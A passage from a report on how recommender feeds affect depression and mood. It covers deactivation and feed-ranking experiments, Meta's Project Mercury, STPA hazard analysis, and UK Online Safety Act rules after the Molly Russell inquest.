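The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, which is the accepted risk of a false alarm when the two rankings have the same effect, and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed, so 0.025 standard deviations would take about 25,000 per group. If only half of the users answer, the platform must enrol twice as many. Adjusting for scores on the first questionnaire cuts the required number by about half if they have a correlation of 0.7 with the later scores.

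The platform must also decide what counts as passing. An experiment with 200 people per group might find an increase of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.24. The platform could truthfully report no statistically significant harm, although the data are compatible with an increase nearly five times the limit. Under a stricter rule, a ranking would pass only if the whole interval lay below the limit. Rankings tested in small studies would usually fail for lack of evidence, which would give the platform a reason to recruit more people. With 6,300 people per group, a ranking that had no effect would pass about four times in five.

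### Paying people to leave

The largest experiments on social media and mood tested what happens when people stop using a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two that ran before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They randomly chose 27 per cent and offered them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The others got $25 to deactivate for the first week only, so that everyone knew they were in a deactivation study. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

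| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Improvement in the combined index (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Approximate 95% interval, derived from other published figures | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Improvement on the depression question alone | 0.039 | 0.026 |

The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of emotional state. Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials in which the average effect of psychological treatments, such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, was a little under five times as large. The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the researchers' standard for significance after their planned correction for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political.

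An earlier experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and others, 2020), paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their subjective well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026). The comparison in the 2025 paper covers 1,637 people from the 2018 experiment. In 2018, people who had felt worse at the start benefited more, but the much larger 2020 experiments found no significant difference of this kind.

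Neither result measures the effect of a recommender. Deactivating an account removes the ranking together with friends' posts, advertisements, comments and notifications. It also frees time that people spend on other things. In 2020, tracking software on some participants' phones showed that about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore mostly compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps rather than with life offline.

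A harmful ranking could go undetected in such an experiment. If contact with friends improved people's mood by 0.05 standard deviations and the ranking worsened it by the same amount, leaving the platform would not change their mood, even though a better ranking would improve it. A platform could also harm people through something other than its ranking, in which case changing the feed would not remove the harm.

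The 2020 results are also limited by who took part. Meta placed invitations at the top of 10.6 million Facebook feeds and 2.6 million Instagram feeds, and fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the experiment. Allcott and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the platforms' users in politics, education and other recorded characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

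### Project Mercury

Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. Details became public in November 2025 through filings in a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other companies. According to internal documents described in The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The filings allege that Meta then stopped the work and did not publish the findings.

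Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) reports that the project also covered Instagram. It quotes a staff researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another who feared that silence would resemble the tobacco industry's handling of its research on cigarettes. The plaintiffs allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Neither newspaper gives a sample size or an effect size, so readers cannot compare the results with those of the academic experiments.

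Meta disputes this description. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, he called the disputed part a "pilot" within a larger project and said it showed only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. Fast Company reports that he attributed this to "expectation effects", meaning that people's beliefs influence what they feel. It also reports that some staff rejected the company's view that press coverage had tainted the answers. In July 2026, IBTimes UK reported that most of the underlying documents were still not public.

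Stone's objection is reasonable, because people know when they have left Facebook for a week. It also applies to the academic experiments. Making the control group deactivate for a week probably reduced expectation effects, but Allcott and colleagues say they cannot rule them out. The possibility of an expectation effect does not show that the real effect is zero, but it is a reason to run a better experiment. Meta was unusually well placed to do so because it could change people's feeds without telling them which version they had.

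Meta's staff helped with the 2020 academic study under an agreement that gave the independent researchers the final say over the analysis and did not let Meta block publication. The study's published result points in the same direction as the reported findings of Project Mercury, but it does not show why Meta ended that project.

Meta's definition of "problematic use" is disputed, as are its experiments. In Tennessee's trial against the company, a former Facebook safety executive testified that the definition was deficient and lacked data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*.

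### Changing the feed while people stay

An experiment that changes only the ranking comes much closer to testing a recommender. Earlier large experiments of this kind on Facebook and Instagram mainly examined political attitudes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better feeds, added a measure of well-being. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, Reddit and X, then rearranged them, replaced them or added others before they reached the screen.

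The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 adults in the United States. The researchers assigned each person at random to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives. They measured well-being with the WHO-5, a questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their daily life interesting.

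None of the alternatives had a statistically significant effect on well-being. The last column below gives the largest deterioration within the 95 per cent interval.

| Ranking | Change in well-being (standard deviations) | Standard error | Largest deterioration in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.006 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| Move constructive posts up and toxic posts down | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
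| Show posts that challenge political stereotypes | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| Show political posts that appeal to both parties | −0.013 | 0.028 | 0.068 |
| Add posts from reliable news sources | −0.016 | 0.028 | 0.071 |
| All five together | −0.003 | 0.019 | 0.040 |

Stray and colleagues did not set a safety limit. With a limit of 0.05 standard deviations, the five rankings taken together would have passed, but individually three would have failed for lack of data and a fourth would have been borderline. The individual results are the ones that matter, because a platform would deploy one ranking rather than the average of five. So even an experiment with thousands of participants can be too small to show that a particular ranking is within the limit.

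Exposure was also low. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and participants averaged about eight and a half minutes of recorded active time a day across the three platforms. A ranking with no measurable effect at that level of exposure might still affect someone who scrolls on a phone for three hours.

Answers to questions more closely tied to the feed did change. Stray and colleagues asked whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. An index of these answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, even as hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Most of the worsening came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers also asked people in the feed whether reading the platform that day had made them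 angry, sad or disgusted. Few people answered the in-feed questions, and the team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports no effects on any of them.

The experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had a much larger effect, and unexpectedly it made participants' symptoms worse. Their extension hid posts and comments on the same three platforms if a classifier scored their toxicity above 0.33, and closed the gaps so that nothing looked missing. The 664 participants answered the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on self-harm, and the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety. After six weeks, the combined symptoms of people with filtered feeds were 0.15 standard deviations higher than the control group's, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.05 to 0.25. The share with at least moderate symptoms on one of the scales rose by 12.1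 percentage points.

Some of the control group had a random selection of posts hidden instead, and this had no effect on their symptoms. The harm therefore seems to come from losing toxic posts rather than from seeing fewer posts. Hiding toxic posts raised loneliness by 0.34 standard deviations, and the effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people also learn from unpleasant posts what their friends and political allies are arguing about.

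A sample of 664 is small for a surprising result. With a standard error of 0.05, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.14 or larger, and experiments tend to overstate the effects they find near this limit. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a related classifier to move toxic posts down and found no change in well-being. Both results could be right, since moving a post down is milder than hiding it and the WHO-5 measures good moods rather than symptoms. A larger repetition with the same questionnaires would help to show whether they are.

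If the finding holds, it is a serious problem for rules based on item labels. An auditor who checked only the logs would have found that the filter worked as intended, and would have missed the questionnaire result that users were more depressed.

### Averages and promises to each user

These experiments can test a limit on the average because of a convenient piece of algebra. For each user, the effect of a new feed is:

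effect = score with the new feed − score with the old feed

As with Up-Next, nobody can observe the same person's score with both the old feed and the new one, so we can't work out the effect on each person. But the average effect across everyone equals the average score with the new feed minus the average score with the old one, and we can estimate each average from a randomly assigned group.

Suppose that half the people in each group score 4 on the PHQ-9 and half score 12. The new feed may have affected nobody, or it may have raised everyone who would have scored 4 to 12 and lowered everyone who would have scored 12 to 4. The data would be the same in both cases, but in the second, half the users now have moderate depression because of the feed. A questionnaire before the experiment might reveal such an extreme case, but the same ambiguity would remain among people who started with equal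 scores.

In the Up-Next example, a vulnerable minority got much worse while the average rose only slightly. The average would not rise at all if 5 per cent of users got worse by 5 points and 25 per cent improved by 1 point, because the two changes would cancel out.

The data do allow us to estimate the minimum number of people harmed, though not to identify them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated that the share of people above a cutoff rose by 12.1 percentage points. If that estimate is correct, the filter pushed at least 12.1 per cent of participants over the cutoff. The true share would be higher if the filter also brought some people back below it.

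Switching one person back and forth between feeds could take years to reveal a small effect. Suppose someone's PHQ-9 score varies by about 3 points from one fortnight to the next for unrelated reasons, and one feed adds 1 point. Detecting this with 80 per cent power would take about 141 fortnights on each feed, or nearly eleven years in total. The calculation also holds only if the effect disappears as soon as the feed changes, which is unlikely for depression.

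A more practical rule would limit average harm across all users and within certain groups. The 2020 Instagram experiment shows why groups matter. The overall improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, but for women aged 18 to 24 it was 0.111. For every other group by age and sex, it was less than half that and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so they call it exploratory.

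The platform would have to name the groups before the experiment. If it tested 20 groups at the 5 per cent level and the feed affected none of them, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent tests. Each group would also need its own 6,300 people per ranking, or somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusted for earlier scores. If a vulnerable group makes up 5 per cent of users and the platform cannot identify its members in advance, it would have to survey about 126,000 people per ranking to include enough of them.

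### Whether social media causes adolescent depression

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argued in a 2023 essay that social media is a major cause of mental illness in teenage girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers questioned this claim in *Nature* the following year. Allcott and colleagues cite both and note that the debate has relied mainly on trends and correlations, with few experiments.

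Among Americans aged 18 to 24, scores on a standard scale of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, as social media spread. This timing is weak evidence on its own that social media played a causal role, because many other things changed in those years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) provides stronger evidence. Facebook reached American colleges at different times from 2004 onwards, so the researchers could compare students who already had access with those who did not. Access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The deactivation experiments also support a causal role, as does the larger Instagram effect among young women.

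Sceptics can answer that these effects are small and come from the wrong people. The 2020 experiments included only adults, and the college study covered students. For people aged 18 to 24, the estimated effect of leaving Instagram is about a sixth of the deterioration since 2008. The improvement from leaving Facebook was larger for people over 35 than for younger users, which does not fit a simple account in which young people are especially vulnerable.

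When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, sometimes with the opposite sign. How strongly screen time correlates with depression is therefore poor evidence of whether it is harmful.

Researchers also disagree about what an experiment on individuals can show. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who are still online, so the benefit of leaving would look smaller than if the whole class had quit. Someone paid to take a break for a few weeks may also enjoy a benefit that would not last. Allcott and colleagues warn that a whole population adopting Instagram over 15 years could have quite different effects from a few weeks without it.

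Access to Facebook probably worsens the mood of some adults slightly, and Instagram may have a larger effect on young women. These experiments do not settle whether the platforms worsen the mood of younger teenagers. Commercial interests have made that question harder to discuss. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to unredacted court documents, Meta set an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Haidt while it rejected its own staff's efforts to study effects on teenagers.

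A recommender can be constrained without first settling whether social media caused the rise in depression. The constraint requires only that one ranking be no worse than another, and a ranking could violate it even if social media had nothing to do with the rise. Proof that social media caused the rise would also not show that rankings were to blame. Facebook had no news feed at the time of the college rollout, so a ranked feed did not cause the harm to those students.

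### Missing answers and answers as targets

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 53 per cent of participants completed at least one later survey, and only 3,739 of the 9,386 completed the last one. The researchers found no sign that the rankings affected who answered. When a ranking does affect who answers, a harmful feed can look safe. Suppose that 10 per cent of users are depressed with the old feed and 12 per cent with the new one. Suppose also that 41 per cent of depressed users on the new feed answer the survey, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. About 10 per cent of respondents will then be depressed on both feeds. The overall response rate will be 50 per cent on the old feed and 49 per cent on the new one, a difference few people would notice.

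Researchers can check how much missing answers might have distorted their results. In the 2020 experiments, people in the deactivation group were about two percentage points more likely to finish the survey than those in the control group. Allcott and colleagues recalculated the effects under unfavourable assumptions about the extra respondents. The Facebook index still improved, but the effect on the Instagram index could have been zero.

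Stray and colleagues believe that six months was long enough to capture lasting effects, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But that experience concerns how people use a platform, and depression may develop more slowly. A longer experiment could detect slower changes, though more people would drop out.

The answers also become less reliable once the recommender learns from them. A system trained to raise scores on a mood question in the feed might learn to show the question after a funny video, or to show it less often to people who seem unhappy. Either change would raise scores without making anyone feel better. To prevent this, the platform could keep the answers out of the training data and have an outside organisation run the survey. Similarly, in the 2020 academic study, the National Opinion Research Corporation ran the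 main surveys, and the researchers filed their analysis plan before the final survey began.

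## From agreed losses to constraints: hazard analysis and co-design

An experiment can show that a new ranking raised PHQ-9 depression scores by a quarter of a point, but not whether that increase is too much or whether the platform should have asked about loneliness instead. Safety engineers have a written procedure for part of the joint discussion that Leqi and Dean called for, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its standard examples are aircraft and power stations.

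### Losses, hazards and constraints

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts with losses, meaning damage to anything that stakeholders value and are not prepared to lose. Stakeholders are people with an interest in the system, such as its users, operators and customers. They list what they value and restate each item as a loss, so "human life" becomes "loss of life or injury". Managers, customers or government regulations may define the losses to consider, and the stakeholders can rank them.

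A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst environmental conditions. For example, a nuclear power station releases radioactive material, the wind blows towards a town, and people die. The engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the town is, so the hazard is the release. The safety constraint is the opposite of the hazard, which here means that the power station must not release radioactive material. The constraint does not specify how to achieve this, because engineers who choose a solution too early can miss better ones.

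By these definitions, a user's worsening depression is a loss. The hazard has to be a property of the feed, because a platform controls what it shows but only partly influences anyone's mood. The formula for Up-Next limited the user's hidden state, whereas STPA produces a rule about the feed, which engineers can check in the logs. Someone still has to test the assumed link between feed and mood.

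The analysts then assign each constraint to one or more controllers, which may be software, people or organisations. They work out what information each controller needs and what feedback would provide it. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skidding. Drawing this control structure can reveal controllers that lack the feedback they need, or feedback that goes to people with no power to act on it. Facebook had the second problem in 2020, when staff who understood the damage done by reshares could propose a remedy but could not launch it.

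### Applications to machine learning

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, applied STPA to software that scores American patients for their risk of misusing prescription drugs. The software's stated goals were to reduce addiction and prevent overdoses, but the score targeted drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs. The team concluded that reducing diversion could increase deaths. A recommender that optimizes for clicks as a proxy for its users' benefit has the same kind of gap between goal and target. Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA specialist did the analysis, working from manuals and other public documents. They warn that the results of an STPA depend heavily on the participants' expertise.

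People disagree about what counts as harm from AI, whereas engineers can agree that an aircraft crash is a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) found that the steps of STPA still worked, with adaptations, for a sepsis alarm for premature babies, an automatic insulin system and an image generator. The losses it listed for the insulin system included death or injury, but also a loss of comfort and autonomy. It also found that retraining or updating a model can change its behaviour faster than anyone revises the safeguards, a danger that traditional STPA does not usually consider. Recommenders that learn from each day's clicks would be especially exposed to this danger.

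Tran's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, comes closest to the present problem. Tran interviewed 12 female university students in Hue, Vietnam. The students saw TikTok as a friendly companion that offered excitement, knowledge and social contact, and they had formed the habit of using it without noticing. Tran identified three losses: time, the capacity for sustained attention, and exposure to varied role models. These gradual harms were hard to fit into STPA, so Tran shifted the analysis from the losses to the habit itself, with the aim of preventing repeated impulsive use. Tran's recommendations to Vietnam's government include measures of user wellness and strict rules on features that promote daily use.

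The thesis shows that an analyst can turn a vague worry about a feed into specific requirements. Twelve interviews can't establish how common the losses are, or whether TikTok caused them. Tran also identified losses on behalf of people who mostly liked the product, which raises the question of whose losses they were.

STPA takes time that product teams may not have. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about STPA and another safety method. Speaking from first impressions rather than experience, the practitioners thought the methods could give useful structure to their work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and mainly used where lives are at stake. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that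 a more detailed analysis makes people more likely to mistake passing it for being safe.

### A worked example for a video feed

In this invented example, a short-video platform brings together users, clinicians, engineers and managers. They agree on two losses:

- L1: a user's depression worsens.
- L2: a user loses access to videos that help them or that they want to see.

Without L2, an empty feed would be a perfect solution.

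The group's first suggested hazards fail the handbook's tests. "The user is depressed" describes the environment, not the system. "The software mislabels a video" describes a fault in a single component, which is a possible cause of a hazard. "The feed is unsafe" is circular. "The feed shows sad videos" describes something a feed must sometimes do, just as an aircraft must sometimes be in the air. The group settles on "the feed fills with videos about hopelessness or self-harm that the user did not ask for".

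Jamie and colleagues found feeds close to this in their TikTok audit, although many of the mental health videos in them were supportive. The audit used automated accounts, so it could not show how such a feed affects a person's mood.

Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that such videos must not exceed 10 per cent of any user's feed over any seven days. A second constraint requires the platform to detect any breach within a day and bring the share back down. Someone who watches 700 videos a week could still see 70 of these videos in one night, so the group might add a nightly limit.

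Most of the steps combine a value judgement with a question of fact.

| Step | Example | Value judgement | Question of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A user's depression worsens | Whether the platform must prevent this, and how it ranks against L2 | Whether a person's depression has worsened |
| Hazard | The feed fills with unrequested videos about hopelessness or self-harm | How much evidence of danger is enough to act on | Whether such a feed can worsen depression |
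| Constraint | At most 10 per cent over seven days | How much access to give up for how much protection | What limits of 5, 10 or 20 per cent would do to mood and access |
| Check | Daily share in the logs, corrected by human reviewers | How much error to accept | What the share is, and how often the labels are wrong |
| Responsible person | The head of recommendations | Who should answer for a breach | Whether this person sees the figures and can change the ranking |

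The daily check needs human reviewers because the labels are unreliable. Suppose the logged share is 8 per cent for a group of heavy users, and reviewers find that 65 per cent of the flagged videos and 7 per cent of the unflagged ones are about hopelessness or self-harm. The true share is 0.08 × 0.65 + 0.92 × 0.07, or 11.6 per cent. The group is therefore above the limit on average, even though the logged share is within it.

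Even a perfect count would show only that the platform had obeyed the constraint. To find out whether the constraint prevents the loss, the group would need a randomised experiment that compares feeds with and without the limit. If users' symptoms got worse with the limit, as they did with the toxicity filter that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested, the group would have to revise its choice of hazard, which STPA allows at any stage.

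In STPA's third step, the analysts consider how each of a controller's actions could cause a loss. Here the main action is for the ranking software to show fewer of these videos. If it fails to act, the hazard remains. If it acts three weeks late, a user may see the unrestricted feed throughout the worst part of an episode. If it hides videos by people who have recovered, or continues to hide videos after a user has asked for them, the result is L2. In the fourth step, they look for reasons these things might happen, such as a wrong label or a retrained model that nobody tested against the limit.

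Naming a responsible person does not guarantee good decisions. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites European Commission research in which people overseeing algorithmic decisions were right only about half the time, mainly because they followed their organisation's goals. A head of recommendations whose bonus depended on watch time would be in a similar position. The group could give the job to someone with no stake in engagement, provided that person had the authority to stop changes to the ranking.

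### Choosing and measuring values

Stray and colleagues start from values, which they define as what people consider important in life. They combined four earlier collections of values into one list and invited members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups, to discuss it. About 40 people came. Of the 29 who described themselves in a survey, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from academia. Almost all the participants were based in the United States, so the researchers added ideas from feminist ethics, African philosophy and other sources. They then edited the results into a list of just over 30 values, including mental health, autonomy, privacy and entertainment.

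They use social science methods for measurement. For each value on their list, they give a definition, examples of indicators that could track it, and examples of design changes that could promote it. They regard measuring values better and estimating a recommender's causal effects as open problems.

In a preprint of the same review, Stray and colleagues use depression as an example to explain why they wrote about values rather than harms. They accept that the choice between the two words is sometimes only a convention. But a rule against contributing to depression doesn't specify what a recommender should show instead, and a system that optimises something needs a definition of good as well as bad. Analysts using STPA also begin by asking people what they value, but they convert the answers into losses. This suits a safety constraint, which only has to rule things out, and leaves the choice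 of objective to someone else.

The workshop participants were experts, and the researchers made the final choices. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) want users to have much more power. They distinguish four levels of user influence. In consultation, designers ask people for their opinions. Involvement gives people more opportunity to contribute to decisions, and participation lets them guide the design and set the agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say in the goals and outcomes, including whether the finished system is good enough to release.

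On online safety, Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of people recovering from eating disorders. A recommender may treat videos about recovery as similar to videos that promote eating disorders, which can distress these users or even lead to a relapse. People with experience of this could identify harms that developers miss, help design measures of those harms, and decide what filters and controls they need. Ekstrand and colleagues argue for this approach but do not test it, and they say that much of the work of adapting these methods to recommenders remains to be done.

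Ekstrand and colleagues give examples of users setting criteria for a recommender, but none concerns mood. In one set of interviews, schoolteachers said that a system recommending reading for their pupils should find varied texts that match the pupils' interests, filter them by reading difficulty, and locate free material that fits the curriculum. In a 2024 study, Smith and others held focus groups in two stages on fairness in social media and dating sites. Participants who provided content or profiles discussed mathematical measures of fairness written by designers, and the researchers encouraged them to formalise their own.

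Young people and clinicians could define the hazard in the video example in the same two stages, first describing the feeds that worry them and then checking what an engineer's formula leaves out. However, nobody can tell by looking at a feed whether it will raise the average PHQ-9 score, whereas a teacher can look at a list of texts and judge whether it suits a class. Ekstrand and colleagues see a similar difficulty with fairness, which often shows only in statistics across many users, and they call for evaluation methods that people without technical training can use.

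### Disagreements about what to prevent

The conflict between protection and autonomy is sharpest when people ask for the material that harms them. Suppose software can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos are bad for people with that condition. Stray and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to override that person's expressed wish to see the videos. The constraint in the worked example partly avoids this question because it limits only unrequested videos, and users can still search for them. This respects the user's choice but gives little protection to someone determined to find the videos.

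An engagement-driven feed may also weaken autonomy, in which case restricting it need not be paternalistic. Tran argues that TikTok makes use an automatic reaction, with little reflection or intention. The thesis also reports the objections that autonomy has several competing definitions and that letting software make small decisions can free people to think about larger ones. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) propose a measure called "barrier-to-exit", which estimates how much effort a user has to make before the system detects that their preferences have changed. A platform could use it to check that users can escape a gloomy feed, or a protective filter they no longer want.

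A platform that treated ordinary sadness as a loss would have to suppress songs about heartbreak and news about wars. Clinical criteria help by separating depression from normal grief or one bad evening. But a strict clinical cutoff would miss someone whose depression score rises from 4 to 9, who is clearly worse off but still below the usual threshold of 10. The group could list worsening symptoms and new cases of depression as separate losses and rank them. Clinicians can say which changes tend to last, but deciding how much temporary distress to accept is a value judgement.

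A vote among users could easily neglect the most vulnerable. If 5 per cent of users are especially vulnerable, a random panel of 40 would include two of them on average, but about 13 per cent of such panels would include none. STPA offers some protection, because the handbook lets the group include a loss that is unacceptable to any one stakeholder, and defines a hazard by the worst conditions rather than typical ones. Applied without limit, these rules would exclude almost everything, since nearly any video could distress somebody. The group could invite extra vulnerable participants and still count L2, the loss of wanted videos, on behalf of everyone else. The handbook's instructions for listing losses include no formula for weighing one group's loss against another's.

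Clinicians and users may also disagree about whether any harm has occurred. The students in Hue enjoyed TikTok, but an outsider concluded that they were losing time and attention to it. A user with severe symptoms may likewise say that videos about depression are the only thing that helps. Clinical questionnaires let researchers compare thousands of people, but they cover only what their designers thought to ask. Users know what a feed feels like and can report losses that no questionnaire covers. However, neither their accounts nor a clinician's diagnosis can replace a randomised experiment for establishing what caused the harm.

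All of this depends on who takes part, and a company usually chooses the participants. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), STPA typically involves designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators, a list that leaves out ordinary users. Ekstrand and colleagues cite critics of "participation-washing", where a company claims to involve people without giving them real influence, and they acknowledge a tension between sharing power and making a profit. They suggest that the first participants nominate others whom the designers overlooked. That would widen the group, but the company would still own the data and decide what to launch.

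An outside body could choose the participants and publish their disagreements, but it would need the company's data to check any constraint they wrote. Companies have a fair claim to take part, because their engineers know what a ranking system can do and what would be lost under a given limit. A legislature can take the choice of hazard away from the company by specifying the hazard in law.

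## British and European law: listed content and assessed risk

British and EU law both specify hazards for recommender systems. Britain's Online Safety Act lists kinds of content that are harmful to children and requires platforms to keep children away from them, which works much like the content labels in the film experiments. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to mental well-being. Each company must therefore do something like its own hazard analysis, which a regulator then checks.

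### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In September 2022 the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. The Independent quotes his finding that the material she viewed had probably harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

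Some of this material was graphic and tended to present self-harm and suicide as inevitable for people with a condition from which nobody recovers. Other items were only "negative or depressing in nature", according to the BBC's *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict* (2022). Walker also found that Instagram's and Pinterest's algorithms had selected some of the content for Molly without her asking for it.

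An inquest establishes how someone died and cannot find a company liable. Walker could review one girl's life from when she was flourishing at school, as the family's solicitors describe it in Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), to her depression and death, but he could not observe how she would have fared without the material. His finding is a judgement of what was likely, and "more than minimal" does not quantify the contribution. The finding also covers everything she viewed, including content from sites she had subscribed to, so it is stronger evidence about the content than about the recommenders.

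Two weeks later Walker sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Molly Russell*, 2022). He asked the government to consider an independent regulator and new legislation (Leigh Day, *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action*, 2022). He also wanted a review to cover the use of algorithms (Computing, *Molly Russell coroner calls for separate social media platforms*). A coroner can recommend such changes but not order them. An online safety bill that was already before Parliament became law a year later.

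### What the Online Safety Act lists

The *Online Safety Act 2023* divides content that is harmful to children into three classes.

| Class | Content | Duty of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority | Pornography, and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it |
| Priority | Bullying, abuse, incitement to hatred, serious violence, dangerous stunts and harmful substances | Protect children in the age groups at risk |
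| Non-designated | Anything else with "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children" | Protect children in the age groups at risk |

Content about depression falls into one of the first two classes only if it also does something on the list, such as encouraging suicide. Much of the merely depressing material that Molly Russell saw would therefore have to come under the third class, if the Act covered it at all.

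The test for the third class resembles the depression constraint for the Up-Next feed. "Significant harm" corresponds to the constraint's threshold and "an appreciable number" to its tolerance, but Parliament gave no figure for either.

In Britain, Parliament wrote most of the list. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, added two kinds of content to the third class: content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair, and content that shames or stigmatises people for their bodies. Ofcom reports that its researchers heard from over 27,000 children and 13,000 parents while it prepared its codes of practice. This was consultation in Ekstrand and colleagues' terms, because Ofcom made the decisions itself.

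The scheme covers only users under 18, so its list does not protect a depressed 19-year-old whose feed fills with lawful videos about hopelessness. Fenwick (2026) describes it as a "legal but harmful" scheme for children, alongside duties on illegal content that protect everyone. The illegal content includes offences linked to suicide and self-harm, a category the government widened after the Act passed. MLex's *Self-harm content to become priority offense under UK Online Safety Act* (2025) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced in September 2025 that encouraging or assisting serious self-harm would become a "priority offence", with duties covering adults as well as children.

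### Feeds under Ofcom's codes

Ofcom's children's codes, published in April 2025, require any service with a recommender system and a medium or high risk of harmful content to filter such content from children's feeds (Society for Computers & Law, *Ofcom publishes final guidance on protecting children under Online Safety Act 2023*). The strictness of the rule depends on the class of content. Ofcom's 2024 proposal required platforms to filter out the most harmful content and make other harmful content less visible and prominent. Children must also be able to indicate what they do not want to see in their feeds.

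The rule for primary priority content is a hard limit. The rule for the other classes, which covers depression content, is closer to a penalty. techUK's *Ofcom publishes Protection of Children Codes of Practice and guidance* reports that the final codes extended some measures to non-designated content.

Lowering the ranking scores of harmful videos may not protect the children who most need protection. Suppose a platform halves the score of every video it identifies as depression content, and a girl who watches such videos to the end has a predicted score of 0.9 for the next one and 0.3 for a video about dogs. After halving, the depression video scores 0.45 and still comes first. For a boy with scores of 0.4 and 0.3, halving lowers the depression video to 0.2, so the dog video comes first. The platform has reduced the prominence of depression content for both children, but the girl, who has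 the stronger habit, still sees it at the top of her feed.

The final codes also cover videos that moderators have not yet reviewed. Figueiredo (2025), in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*, reports that platforms must go beyond content already flagged as harmful and take a more "precautionary" approach. For instance, a platform might keep a new video out of children's feeds because its hashtags suggest self-harm, before anyone has watched it. This lets fewer harmful videos through but holds back more harmless or helpful ones. Labelling is unreliable here, as the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues found for videos about recovery.

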